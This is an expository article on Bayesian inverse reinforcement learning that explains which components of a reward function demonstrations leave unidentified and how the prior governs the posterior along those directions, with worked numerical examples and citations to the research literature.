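# What Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning reports about the parts of a reward that demonstrations cannot identify

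## What is a posterior over reward functions?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, a rule that scores what happens with a number, from the agent's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects a high total reward. Bayesian IRL infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess. The person or agent under observation is called the demonstrator. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives as examples a worker choosing between job offers, a physician choosing treatments and a pilot flying a helicopter. In each case, the data are a log of situations and choices that doesn't include rewards.

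*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the Bayesian version and described two uses for it. In reward learning, the goal is to estimate the reward itself, as when a psychologist models what an animal wants. In apprenticeship learning, the reward is a means to building a machine that acts well by the demonstrator's standards. An estimate can fail at the first task and still succeed at the second, because quite different rewards can make the same actions optimal.

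### The decision problem

Most IRL work models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The reward function R assigns a number to each state or state-action pair. In IRL, the analyst usually knows every part of the MDP except R.

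A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The value of a policy at state s, written V^π(s), is the total discounted reward that the policy collects on average from s onwards. The Q-function asks the same question one action at a time:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′), summing over next states s′.

The Q-function of a policy π gives the return from taking action a now and following π afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and Q∗ is its Q-function. Bayesian IRL takes a lot of computation because computing Q∗ from a reward function requires solving the whole planning problem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) notes that older algorithms may have to do this thousands of times in a single run.

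### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Bayesian inference needs two inputs. The prior p(R) is a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood p(D | R) is the probability of the demonstrations D if R were the true reward. Bayes' rule combines them into the reward posterior, the distribution after the update:

p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D).

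The denominator p(D) does not depend on R. It only makes the probabilities add up to one.

For an MDP with a hundred states and one reward per state, the posterior is a distribution over a hundred-dimensional space, which nobody can view directly. People usually plot a marginal distribution, which is the distribution of one component alone. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, a text on single-patient medical trials, obtains it by integrating over all the other parameters. A credible interval summarizes the marginal as a range. For example, a 95% credible interval for the reward at some state contains that reward with posterior probability 95%. This probability is conditional on the prior as well as the data, and the interval for one state averages over the possible rewards at the other states, weighted by their posterior probability.

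Ramachandran and Amir argue for a posterior over reward functions because a typical IRL problem contains too little information to pick a single one, even though a single one would be easier to use. In their four-state example MDP, one action taken in state s1 leads to s1, s2 or s3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The demonstrator's policy keeps steering back towards s1. A reward at s1 would explain this behaviour, but so would a reward at s2 or s3, since the demonstrator can reach either from s1.

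Other IRL methods handle this difficulty with a tie-breaking rule. Maximum-margin methods, for example, prefer the reward under which the demonstrated policy outperforms the alternatives by the most. Such a rule selects one reward but doesn't show how many others would have fitted equally well. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) describes the extreme case, a reward function that gives the same number everywhere. Every policy is optimal under this reward, so it is consistent with anything an optimal demonstrator might do.

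### The model of Ramachandran and Amir

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximize total reward, rather than exploring, and that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time. The second assumption lets them treat the observed state-action pairs as independent given the reward. The probability of each choice then rises exponentially with its optimal Q-value. With the normalizing denominator in full, as Choi and Kim write it, the likelihood is

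p(D | R) = Π exp(β Q∗(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q∗(s, a′; R)),

where the product runs over the observed pairs (s, a) and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. A demonstrator who follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational, after the distribution of the same form in physics.

The rationality parameter β (α in some papers) sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. Suppose one of two actions has a Q-value higher by 1. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random. At β = 1 they choose the better action about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99%. Because the model gives mistakes some probability, a single odd choice makes a reward function less probable without ruling it out.

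This likelihood remains the standard one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses it unchanged for tasks as large as Atari games played from raw pixels. Economists who study sequences of choices derived a similar likelihood in a different way. In their models, as Kang explains, the chooser maximizes reward plus a private random shock, and if the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the same exponential form. The two models agree for a single decision but differ in how they value the future. Ramachandran and Amir use the Q-values of an optimal planner, whereas Kang's Q-values replace the maximum over later actions with a smoothed maximum.

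Ramachandran and Amir mostly use a prior that draws the reward at each state independently from one distribution, which they choose based on what the analyst knows about the problem.

| Prior | Density for the reward r at one state | When they suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a box | constant for r between −Rmax and Rmax | No prior knowledge beyond a bound on rewards |
| Improper flat | 1 for every real r | No wish to specify even a bound |
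| Gaussian | proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) | Most states have negligible reward |
| Laplace | proportional to exp(−∣r∣/2σ) | Most states have negligible reward |
| Beta | proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), with x = r/Rmax | Planning problems: a few goal states with high reward, low reward elsewhere |

The flat prior is "improper" because its total probability is infinite, so it is not strictly a probability distribution. The Beta prior concentrates its probability at the two ends of the range. In the first paper on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, Ramachandran and Amir also tried a prior that links states, for simulated adventure games in which a player hunts for treasure in a dungeon. States that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, probably have related rewards. A prior that encoded this (an Ising prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets) recovered the rewards markedly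 better than the uniform and Gaussian priors did.

Except in special cases, the resulting posterior has no closed-form formula, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it with an algorithm named PolicyWalk. To check the samples on a small problem with 16 states, they gathered the randomly generated rewards that had led a simulated demonstrator to produce the same trajectory, and plotted them next to the posterior samples for two of the states. The two sets of points looked alike, as they should, because a reward posterior is meant to be the spread of rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by how plausible they were to begin with.

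Any single summary of a posterior can mislead. Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row, where the rewards of the middle three are known and the demonstrator acts optimally in every state. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean was a reward function whose optimal policy differs from the demonstrator's in the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it differed in two states. They conclude that one should report the most probable reward function instead of the mean. This corrects the policy in their example, but it omits the width of the distribution around that function, which is the reason for computing a posterior.

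### One state, two actions

The central difficulty already shows up in the smallest problem that offers a choice. Take one state and two actions, with rewards r1 and r2, and let the problem end after one decision, so that each action's Q-value is just its reward. (Rewards here have to attach to actions, as they do in Choi and Kim's version of the model. Ramachandran and Amir's rewards depend on the state alone, which would make the two actions equally good.) The probability that the demonstrator takes the first action is

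exp(βr1) / (exp(βr1) + exp(βr2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)), where d = r1 − r2.

The probability of a demonstration depends on the two rewards only through their difference d. If β = 1, the rewards (1, 0), (101, 100) and (−4, −5) all lead the demonstrator to take the first action 73% of the time. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes their sum, r1 + r2, but not the probability of any demonstration.

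The sum is therefore an unidentified direction, meaning that changes to the reward along it have no effect on the demonstrations. The difference d is identified, because unlimited demonstrations would determine it exactly, given β. All the pairs with the same d form an equivalence class, a set of rewards that produce the same behaviour under the assumed model of the demonstrator. On a graph with r1 on one axis and r2 on the other, each class is a diagonal line. The demonstrations can show which line the true reward is on, but not its position along that line.

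This conclusion depends on keeping the denominator of the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir write the denominator as a constant Z and drop it when they analyse their sampler, although it varies with the reward. Without it, a single choice of the first action would have a likelihood proportional to exp(βr1), which favours a larger r1 whatever r2 is, and the analyst would seem to learn about the sum from choices that carry no information about it. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) makes the general point that leaving out the normalizing term is harmless when it is the same for every candidate reward, but otherwise introduces errors into what a robot learns.

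Larger problems have more unidentified directions. These include potential-based shaping, the value of things the demonstrator never had a choice about, and, in some models, the overall scale of the reward. In each case, changing the reward along that direction leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the change cannot be detected from any log of demonstrations, however long.

### Two sources of uncertainty

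A reward posterior can be wide for two unrelated reasons. One is a shortage of demonstrations. Suppose β = 1 and the demonstrator took the first action 73 times out of 100. With a flat prior on d, the 95% credible interval for d runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.5. After 10,000 choices in the same proportion, it runs from 0.95 to 1.04. This kind of uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.

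The other reason is the unidentified direction, r1 + r2. Choices carry no direct information about this sum, whether there are a hundred or ten thousand of them, so any spread the posterior has along that direction comes from the prior.

Economists have long distinguished statistical imprecision from identification problems. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, explains that statistical imprecision comes from seeing only a sample, while identification problems would persist if the sample grew without bound. He judges that identification problems are often the dominant ones. Within Bayesian IRL, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues give both as reasons for wanting a distribution over rewards: several rewards can explain the behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations, and a limited set of demonstrations adds further uncertainty.

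*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that accumulating data can eliminate the first kind of uncertainty. The posterior from its method contracts to the equivalence class of the true reward, meaning that it concentrates on that class as data accumulate, provided that the prior gives some probability to rewards that predict nearly the same behaviour as the true one. The theorem measures the distance between two rewards by how far apart their predicted demonstrations are, so two members of one class are at distance zero. It therefore doesn't constrain how the probability divides among the members of the class. In the two-action example, the posterior would contract onto the correct diagonal line but remain stretched out along it.

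Adding a third option can identify r1 and r2 individually, which more demonstrations of the original choice cannot do. If the demonstrator can also walk away, and the analyst knows that walking away has reward 0, then the ratio of how often the demonstrator takes the first action to how often it walks away is exp(βr1), which determines r1. The same comparison for the second action determines r2. If the analyst only assumes the 0 for convenience, the observed choices still determine only differences, now among three rewards instead of two.

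## Which changes to a reward leave behaviour unchanged?

Adding the same constant to both rewards in the one-state problem is the simplest of many changes that leave behaviour the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) catalogue these changes in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a model of the demonstrator as a function from rewards to behaviour, so which rewards are equivalent depends on the demonstrator the analyst assumes. For example, multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not affect an optimal demonstrator's behaviour, but it can change the choices of a Boltzmann-rational one.

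Their rewards take the general form R(s, a, s′), so the reward for a step can depend on the state it leads to as well as the starting state and the action.

### Four kinds of change

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state and is 0 in terminal states. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the transformation in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) and proved that it preserves the set of optimal policies in every MDP.

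Shaping has no effect on choices because the added terms cancel. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). This term doesn't depend on what the demonstrator does from s₀, so it changes the return of every action available there by the same amount.

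Suppose a person can be in a cold room or a warm room, and at each step either stays or moves to the other room. Let γ = 0.9. Reward 1 in the table gives 1 for each step the person stays in the warm room. Shaping it with Φ = 0 in the cold room and Φ = 10 in the warm room produces reward 2.

| Choice | Reward 1 | Shaping term | Reward 2 | Q∗ under reward 1 | Q∗ under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
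| Cold room, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Cold room, move | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Warm room, stay | 1 | −1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Warm room, move | 0 | −10 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

Under reward 2, the person gets nothing from being warm, but gains 9 on entering the warm room and loses 10 on leaving it. The two rewards give very different accounts of what the person wants, but under both, moving is worth 0.9 more than staying in the cold room, and staying is worth 1.9 more than moving in the warm room. So under either reward, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 leaves the cold room 71% of the time and stays in the warm room 87% of the time.

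Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping. In a problem that never ends, a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state adds c to every reward. In the one-decision problem, a potential of −c in the single state adds c to both rewards, so the sum r1 + r2 is a shaping direction.

Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a constant greater than 0. All Q-values change in proportion, so the best action stays the best, but the gaps between Q-values change. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's choice probabilities depend on those gaps. If the rewards in the two-room example double, the same person with β = 1 leaves the cold room 86% of the time instead of 71%, and stays in the warm room 98% of the time instead of 87%.

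Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for the outcomes of an action but preserves their average. Suppose a bus is on time with probability 0.8 and late with probability 0.2. A reward of 1 for arriving on time and −4 for arriving late averages 0, and so does a reward of 0 for both. A passenger has to decide before knowing whether the bus will be late, and Q-values are averages, so the two rewards lead to the same choices. Redistribution is possible only if the reward depends on the next state.

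Finally, the reward can vary freely on unreachable transitions, which are steps that no path from the starting states includes. If the two-room house also has an attic but no way up to it, the rewards for actions in the attic can take any values without changing behaviour.

### What each demonstrator leaves open

For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known β, Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.3 that the policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Their proof starts from the advantage of each action, which is its Q-value minus the Q-value of the best action in that state. The choice probabilities π(a | s) determine it:

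A∗(s, a) = (1/β) log( π(a | s) / π(a∗ | s) ), where a∗ is the most frequent action in s.

If two rewards give the same advantages, shaping one of them by the difference between their value functions makes their Q-functions equal. The Q-function determines the average reward for each action, which is Q∗(s, a) minus the average discounted value of the next state. Two rewards with the same Q-function can therefore differ only by redistribution.

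The same theorem covers an entropy-regularised demonstrator, who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy (randomness) of their own choices, where λ corresponds to 1/β. This demonstrator also chooses with exponential probabilities, but plans with the smoothed maximum that Kang uses.

If the analyst knows β or λ, scaling is not on the list for either demonstrator. If β is unknown, scaling belongs on the list, because the choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward. A demonstrator with β = 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 0.5 and twice the reward.

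An optimal demonstrator leaves much more of the reward undetermined, because their choices show which action is best but not by how much. Theorem 3.2 amounts to a recipe for building every reward in the class. Each state s can be given any number Ψ(s) as its new optimal value. The average reward plus the discounted average of Ψ at the next state must then equal Ψ(s) for each optimal action and be less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Scaling and shaping are special cases, but the recipe also allows changes that differ between states. For example, the best action's lead could grow from 0.9 to 50 in the cold room while shrinking from 1.9 to 0.01 in the warm room.

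This theorem assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time, so the analyst can treat any action that never occurs as suboptimal. Without that assumption, the constant reward that Choi and Kim describe would fit any behaviour.

In practice, analysts observe trajectories instead of the policy. Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised demonstrators take every action occasionally, so unlimited trajectories include choices in every reachable state. For these demonstrators, the only added ambiguity is that rewards on unreachable transitions can take any value (Theorem 3.4). Optimal demonstrators avoid many states that they could reach. The rewards in those states can vary widely, as long as the rewards for steps leading there compensate enough to keep going there from becoming optimal (Theorem 3.6). If a person never enters the pantry, a large reward for eating the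 food inside is consistent with their behaviour only if entering carries a large enough penalty.

| Demonstrator, observed through trajectories | Shaping, redistribution and unreachable transitions | Scale | Relative size of the gaps between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised, β or λ known | open | identified | identified |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised, β or λ unknown | open | open | identified |
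| Optimal | open | open | open |

### How many dimensions stay open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward in the class of an entropy-regularised demonstrator. Their reward f(s, a) depends on the state and the action. Let v(s) be the demonstrator's optimal value in state s, including the entropy bonus. The demonstrator's choice probabilities are

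π(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − v(s)) / λ ), where Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)].

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The policy and the value function together therefore determine the reward. The policy does not restrict the value function, because for any function v, the formula yields a reward for which π is the optimal policy and v is the optimal value function (Cao and colleagues, Theorem 1).

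Substituting f from the formula into the equation that defines the optimal value, v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) with the sum over actions, confirms this. Q(s, a) then equals λ log π(a | s) + v(s), so the right-hand side becomes v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s). The probabilities add up to 1, so the second term is 0 and the right-hand side equals v(s). The equation has no other solution when γ is below 1. Cao and colleagues prove this by comparing v with any other candidate in the states where their difference is largest and smallest, and showing that the difference must be 0 in both.

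Counting dimensions leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy contains n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n dimensions undetermined, one for each value v(s). In an MDP with 100 states and 4 actions, unlimited demonstrations determine 300 of the 400 dimensions. With two actions per state, they determine half. In the two-room example, the demonstrations determine the two gaps, 0.9 and 1.9, but not the potentials of the two rooms.

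The count is the same for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, whose behaviour is consistent with any reward of the form A∗(s, a) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], where v is again arbitrary. Restricting rewards to the form R(s, a) still leaves all n dimensions open. The shaping term γΦ(s′) depends on the next state, but replacing Φ(s′) with its average over the next states gives a term that depends only on s and a and has the same effect on the Q-values. Skalse and colleagues suggest in an appendix that rewards of the form R(s, a) usually allow fewer shaping transformations, which is true of the shaping formula without this averaging.

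Counting n dimensions is of little use when there are infinitely many states, such as the possible positions of a robot arm. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend the classification to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for problems with a fixed number of steps. They prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ only by the averaged form of shaping and by changes on state-action pairs that have probability zero.

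If a reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from an obstacle, a change in the weights is undetectable exactly when the resulting change in reward gives no action an advantage over any other. The undetectable changes are the ones that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the demonstrator's optimal total value with respect to the weights, maps to zero. These changes are the same whatever the weights are, so an analyst can compute them without knowing the true reward. If no nonzero combination of the features amounts to a shaping term, every nonzero change in the weights is detectable, and unlimited data determine the weights completely. In that case the analyst's choice of features has ruled out shaping, which the data alone could not have done.

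### Rewards that depend on the state alone

Ramachandran and Amir's rewards depend only on the state, so there are n unknown rewards instead of nk. Most shaping terms depend on the action as well, so adding one to a state-only reward usually gives a reward that the model excludes. To find out what remains open, Cao and colleagues write their formula for two actions, a and b, in the same state and subtract one from the other. The reward and v(s) cancel:

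λ log( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = γ( E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, b] ).

The choices thus determine how much more the demonstrator values the likely results of one action than those of another. The data identify the reward up to an additive constant if these comparisons, taken over all states, determine v up to a constant. When the outcome of each action is certain, this condition holds if a chain of links connects every pair of states. Two states are linked if there is a state from which the demonstrator can choose either one as the next state.

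The chain breaks when situations follow a fixed schedule. Suppose a person chooses a breakfast every morning and a dinner every evening. Mornings and evenings alternate whatever they eat, so the person never chooses between reaching a morning and reaching an evening. Adding 5 to the reward of every morning therefore leaves the person's choices unchanged.

Most policies don't fit any reward that depends only on the state, because there are usually more equations than unknowns. A bad fit is evidence that the demonstrator also cares about the actions themselves. A good fit is weaker evidence that the demonstrator cares only about states, because an n-dimensional family of rewards that depend on both state and action explains the behaviour equally well.

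### Observing more than one environment

A single set of choices cannot determine the values v(s), because it combines the immediate reward with the demonstrator's preferences about the future. Cao and colleagues show that a second set of choices can separate them. Suppose two entropy-regularised demonstrators have the same reward but different discount factors, or act under different transition probabilities. Each demonstrator's choices give a formula for the reward with its own unknown value function. With n states and k actions, equating the two formulas produces nk equations for 2n unknown values. These equations can never determine a constant added to every reward. If they leave nothing else undetermined, the two sets of choices identify the rest of the reward.

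In the two-room example, suppose the analyst also observes a less patient person, with γ = 0.5, β = 1 and the same reward as the first person. If the true reward is 1 for each step spent in the warm room, this person leaves the cold room 62% of the time. If it is 9 for entering the warm room and −10 for leaving it, they leave the cold room 99% of the time. The two rewards were indistinguishable at γ = 0.9, but a few dozen choices by the second person would distinguish them.

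Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action, the analyst places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ hold that action's transition probabilities in the two environments, then stacks the results for all actions. The two demonstrators' behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning it has 2n − 1 linearly independent columns. If the environments differ only in the discount factor, the test reduces to the condition for identifying a state-only reward from one demonstrator. A second discount factor therefore doesn't help in the example with breakfasts and dinners.

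Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Analysts often have to estimate the transition probabilities, and Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors can change the rank. Cao and colleagues point out that if the two environments are almost alike, the equations still determine the reward up to a constant, but small errors in the estimated policies lead to large errors in the reward.

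Some parts of a reward cannot be identified however many demonstrators the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for exogenous variables, which evolve independently of the demonstrator's actions and of everything else in the problem. Their examples from other research include customer demand in inventory control and stock market fluctuations. Suppose a shopkeeper enjoys sunny days. The sunshine adds the same expected amount to the value of every action, so it does not affect what the shopkeeper orders. Observing more shopkeepers, even in other climates, would not reveal this enjoyment. Only a different kind of choice would, such as whether to move the shop to a sunnier town, and the weather would then no longer be exogenous.

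A deadline can help identify a reward as a second environment does, because the future matters less as time runs out. Cao and colleagues consider a reward that stays the same over time and a final reward that the analyst knows. The analyst can then identify the unchanging reward up to a constant by observing how choices change as the deadline approaches. This requires that the demonstrator can reach every state in the same number of steps, and that the possible action sequences lead to sufficiently varied paths.

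These results rely on the noise in the demonstrators' choices. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an optimal demonstrator with state-only rewards and let the analyst choose the environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. The paths don't show whether a second square, y, has a smaller reward that the agent collects on the way, but the analyst can find out by moving the walls. In one layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y has a reward and roughly how it compares with the reward at x.

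Amin and Singh prove that no set of environments can identify the scale of the reward or an additive constant for such an agent. They also prove that a small number of environments can identify everything else to any desired precision, if the analyst can design the transitions. Their method first pairs off the states and makes the agent choose between the two in each pair, repeating this for a few rounds to find the best and worst states. In every other state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent places each state on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 20 environments.

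Few analysts have that much control. Amin and Singh also ran simulations on 10 × 10 grids where they could only add or remove walls. The largest reward was 10, and even with the best of 100 random layouts, methods that used a single environment got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5. Amin, Jiang and Singh continued this work in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). According to Cao and colleagues, that paper also identifies a state-only reward up to scale and an additive constant.

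### Comparing trajectories

People can also provide information about a reward by judging behaviour instead of demonstrating it. In one common method, a person sees two clips and picks the better one. Skalse and colleagues analyse a noisy version in which the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

exp(βG₁) / ( exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂) ),

where G₁ and G₂ are the discounted total rewards of the clips. Suppose that the clips can have any length, and that the person can compare a single step with an empty clip, whose total is 0. If they prefer the step with probability p, the reward for that step is (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)). By their Theorem 3.8, comparisons of this kind identify the reward for every possible transition, including its scale and its additive constant.

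The empty clip serves the same purpose here as the option of walking away with a reward known to be 0. It is unclear what a real person would be judging if they compared a step with nothing. If all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes both totals equally, so the comparisons can't detect it. Shaping is also undetectable, by Theorem 3.9, if the person compares only whole trajectories that begin in the problem's starting states and the potential is the same in all of those states.

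The errors in these comparisons help identify the scale of the reward, because their frequency depends on how much the totals differ. If a person never made an error, their choices would reveal only which clip was better, and the scale could again not be determined. Skalse and colleagues stress that the positive results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data in which the person judges each pair many times.

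### Demonstrators who discount differently

All the results above assume exponential discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, work out which parts of the reward cannot be identified from such demonstrators' behaviour in problems that always end after a limited number of steps.

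A hyperbolic discounter's preferences can reverse as time passes. In Skalse and Abate's example, k is 1, so a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership has reward −1, exercising has reward −16, and the benefits that follow have reward 30. At first, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats the 0 for going home. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better. A naive demonstrator buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated one foresees the reversal and doesn't buy it.

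Skalse and Abate find that the behaviour of noisy versions of both demonstrators determines the reward up to an adjusted form of shaping. As in ordinary shaping, all the Q-values in a state can shift by the same amount Φ(s), but the change in reward that produces this shift has no simple formula, so the analyst has to compute it backwards from the end of the problem.

This ambiguity has worse consequences than the ambiguity under exponential discounting, where all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator have the same optimal policies in the original environment, so a planner with the same γ can use any of them. Skalse and Abate prove that the rewards that fit a hyperbolic discounter can have different optimal policies once a planner discounts them exponentially. This holds in every environment of this type where actions have some influence on where the demonstrator goes, unless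 γ equals 1/(1 + k), the demonstrator's weight on the next step. Even with a correct model of a hyperbolic discounter and unlimited demonstrations, an analyst could still not know which policy would be optimal for an exponential discounter with the same reward.

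## What happens to the prior where demonstrations carry no information?

Two rewards in the same equivalence class make every demonstration equally likely, so no demonstration can change their relative probability. If one has twice the prior density of the other, it also has twice the posterior density. But demonstrations do change the probabilities of whole classes, which can shift or narrow the posterior even for quantities that have no effect on behaviour.

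### Splitting the reward in two

Write the reward as a pair (θ, φ). The identified part θ determines the probability of every demonstration, and φ supplies whatever else it takes to specify the reward. In the problem with one state and two actions, θ is the difference d = r1 − r2, and φ can be the sum r1 + r2. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator in a larger problem, the formula of Cao and colleagues provides a split, with the policy as θ and the value function v as φ. (Many econometricians use the letters the other way round, with φ for the identified part.)

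Any prior on the pair factors into p(θ) p(φ | θ), and the likelihood depends on θ alone. Bayes' rule then gives

p(θ, φ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) p(φ | θ) / p(D) = p(θ | D) p(φ | θ).

Dividing by p(θ | D) leaves

p(φ | θ, D) = p(φ | θ).

For any given θ, the distribution of φ is the same before and after the demonstrations. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) therefore divides prior knowledge into a revisable part, p(θ), and an unrevisable part, p(φ | θ).

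### Indirect learning

Analysts rarely know θ exactly, and they usually plot φ, or a single reward, on its own. The marginal posterior of φ averages the conditional prior over the posterior of θ:

p(φ | D) = ∫ p(φ | θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

If θ and φ are independent under the prior, p(φ | θ) is the same for every θ and the integral equals the prior of φ. If they are dependent, learning θ changes the marginal of φ. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, describe the data in this second case as marginally informative about φ, although they are uninformative about it once θ is given.

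Suppose the prior makes r1 and r2 independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the analyst has seen enough choices to know the difference d = r1 − r2 exactly. The sum s = r1 + r2 has covariance Var(r1) − Var(r2) = 0 with d, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The sum therefore keeps its prior mean of 0 and variance of 2. Since r1 = (s + d)/2, its variance falls from 1 to 2/4 = 1/2, and the same is true of r2. The demonstrations have fixed only the difference between the two rewards, which raises their correlation from 0 to 1. A reader who sees a plot of r1 alone might wrongly conclude that the demonstrations had partly located it.

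If r2 instead has a prior variance of 4, the sum and the difference each have variance 5, and their covariance is 1 − 4 = −3. Once the difference d is known, the standard formulas for Gaussian variables give the sum a mean of (−3/5)d = −0.6d and a variance of 5 − (−3)²/5 = 3.2.

| Quantity | Variances 1 and 1: before, after | Mean after | Variances 1 and 4: before, after | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
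| r1 + r2 | 2, 2 | 0 | 5, 3.2 | −0.6d |
| r1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5d | 1, 0.8 | 0.2d |
| r2 | 1, 0.5 | −0.5d | 4, 0.8 | −0.8d |

Suppose the first action is coffee and the second is tea, and the analyst knows that cafés vary much more in their tea than in their coffee. If a customer prefers the coffee by 1, the most likely explanation is that the tea is bad (−0.8) and the coffee is slightly good (0.2). The expected total is −0.6, so the analyst thinks less of the café's drinks overall, although the customer's choices carry no direct evidence about the total. If the analyst had mistakenly swapped the two variances, the same choices would have given an expected total of +0.6.

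Demonstrations reduce uncertainty about the sum only indirectly, and the reduction soon levels off. With prior variances 1 and 4, the variance of the sum given the data is 3.2 + 0.36 Var(d | D). If β = 1 and the customer takes coffee 73 times out of 100, Var(d | D) is about 0.05 and the variance of the sum is about 3.22. Another 9,900 choices in the same proportion would lower it only to 3.20.

Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, sums up the general situation as "no Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior on all the parameters always makes a Bayesian analysis possible, but the data leave the marginal distributions of some quantities unchanged. If r1 and r2 have equal prior variances, their sum is such a quantity. If the variances are 1 and 4, the quantity is 4r1 + r2, because its covariance with d is 4 − 4 = 0. The prior thus determines which quantity keeps its distribution,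 but it does not affect which changes to the reward leave behaviour the same.

Poirier also warns that an improper prior can lead to an improper posterior. The flat prior on Ramachandran and Amir's list has this problem in the two-action example, because the posterior density is constant along each infinitely long diagonal line of equivalent rewards. The difference d can still have a proper posterior, but r1, r2 and their sum have none.

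### Other ways a prior can link the two parts

Among priors that treat r1 and r2 as independent, only Gaussians with equal variances also make their sum and difference independent. With any other independent prior, learning the difference d changes the distribution of the sum, even if the mean stays the same.

Under the uniform prior, with each reward between −1 and 1, the sum r1 + r2 ranges from −2 to 2 before any demonstrations and has variance 2/3. If the difference d = r1 − r2 turns out to be 1, then r1 must lie between 0 and 1 and r2 between −1 and 0, so the sum lies between −1 and 1 and its variance is 1/3. If d is 2, the rewards must be exactly 1 and −1, so the sum is 0. An analyst who chose the bound for convenience would then report complete certainty about the sum, which the demonstrator's choices cannot reveal.

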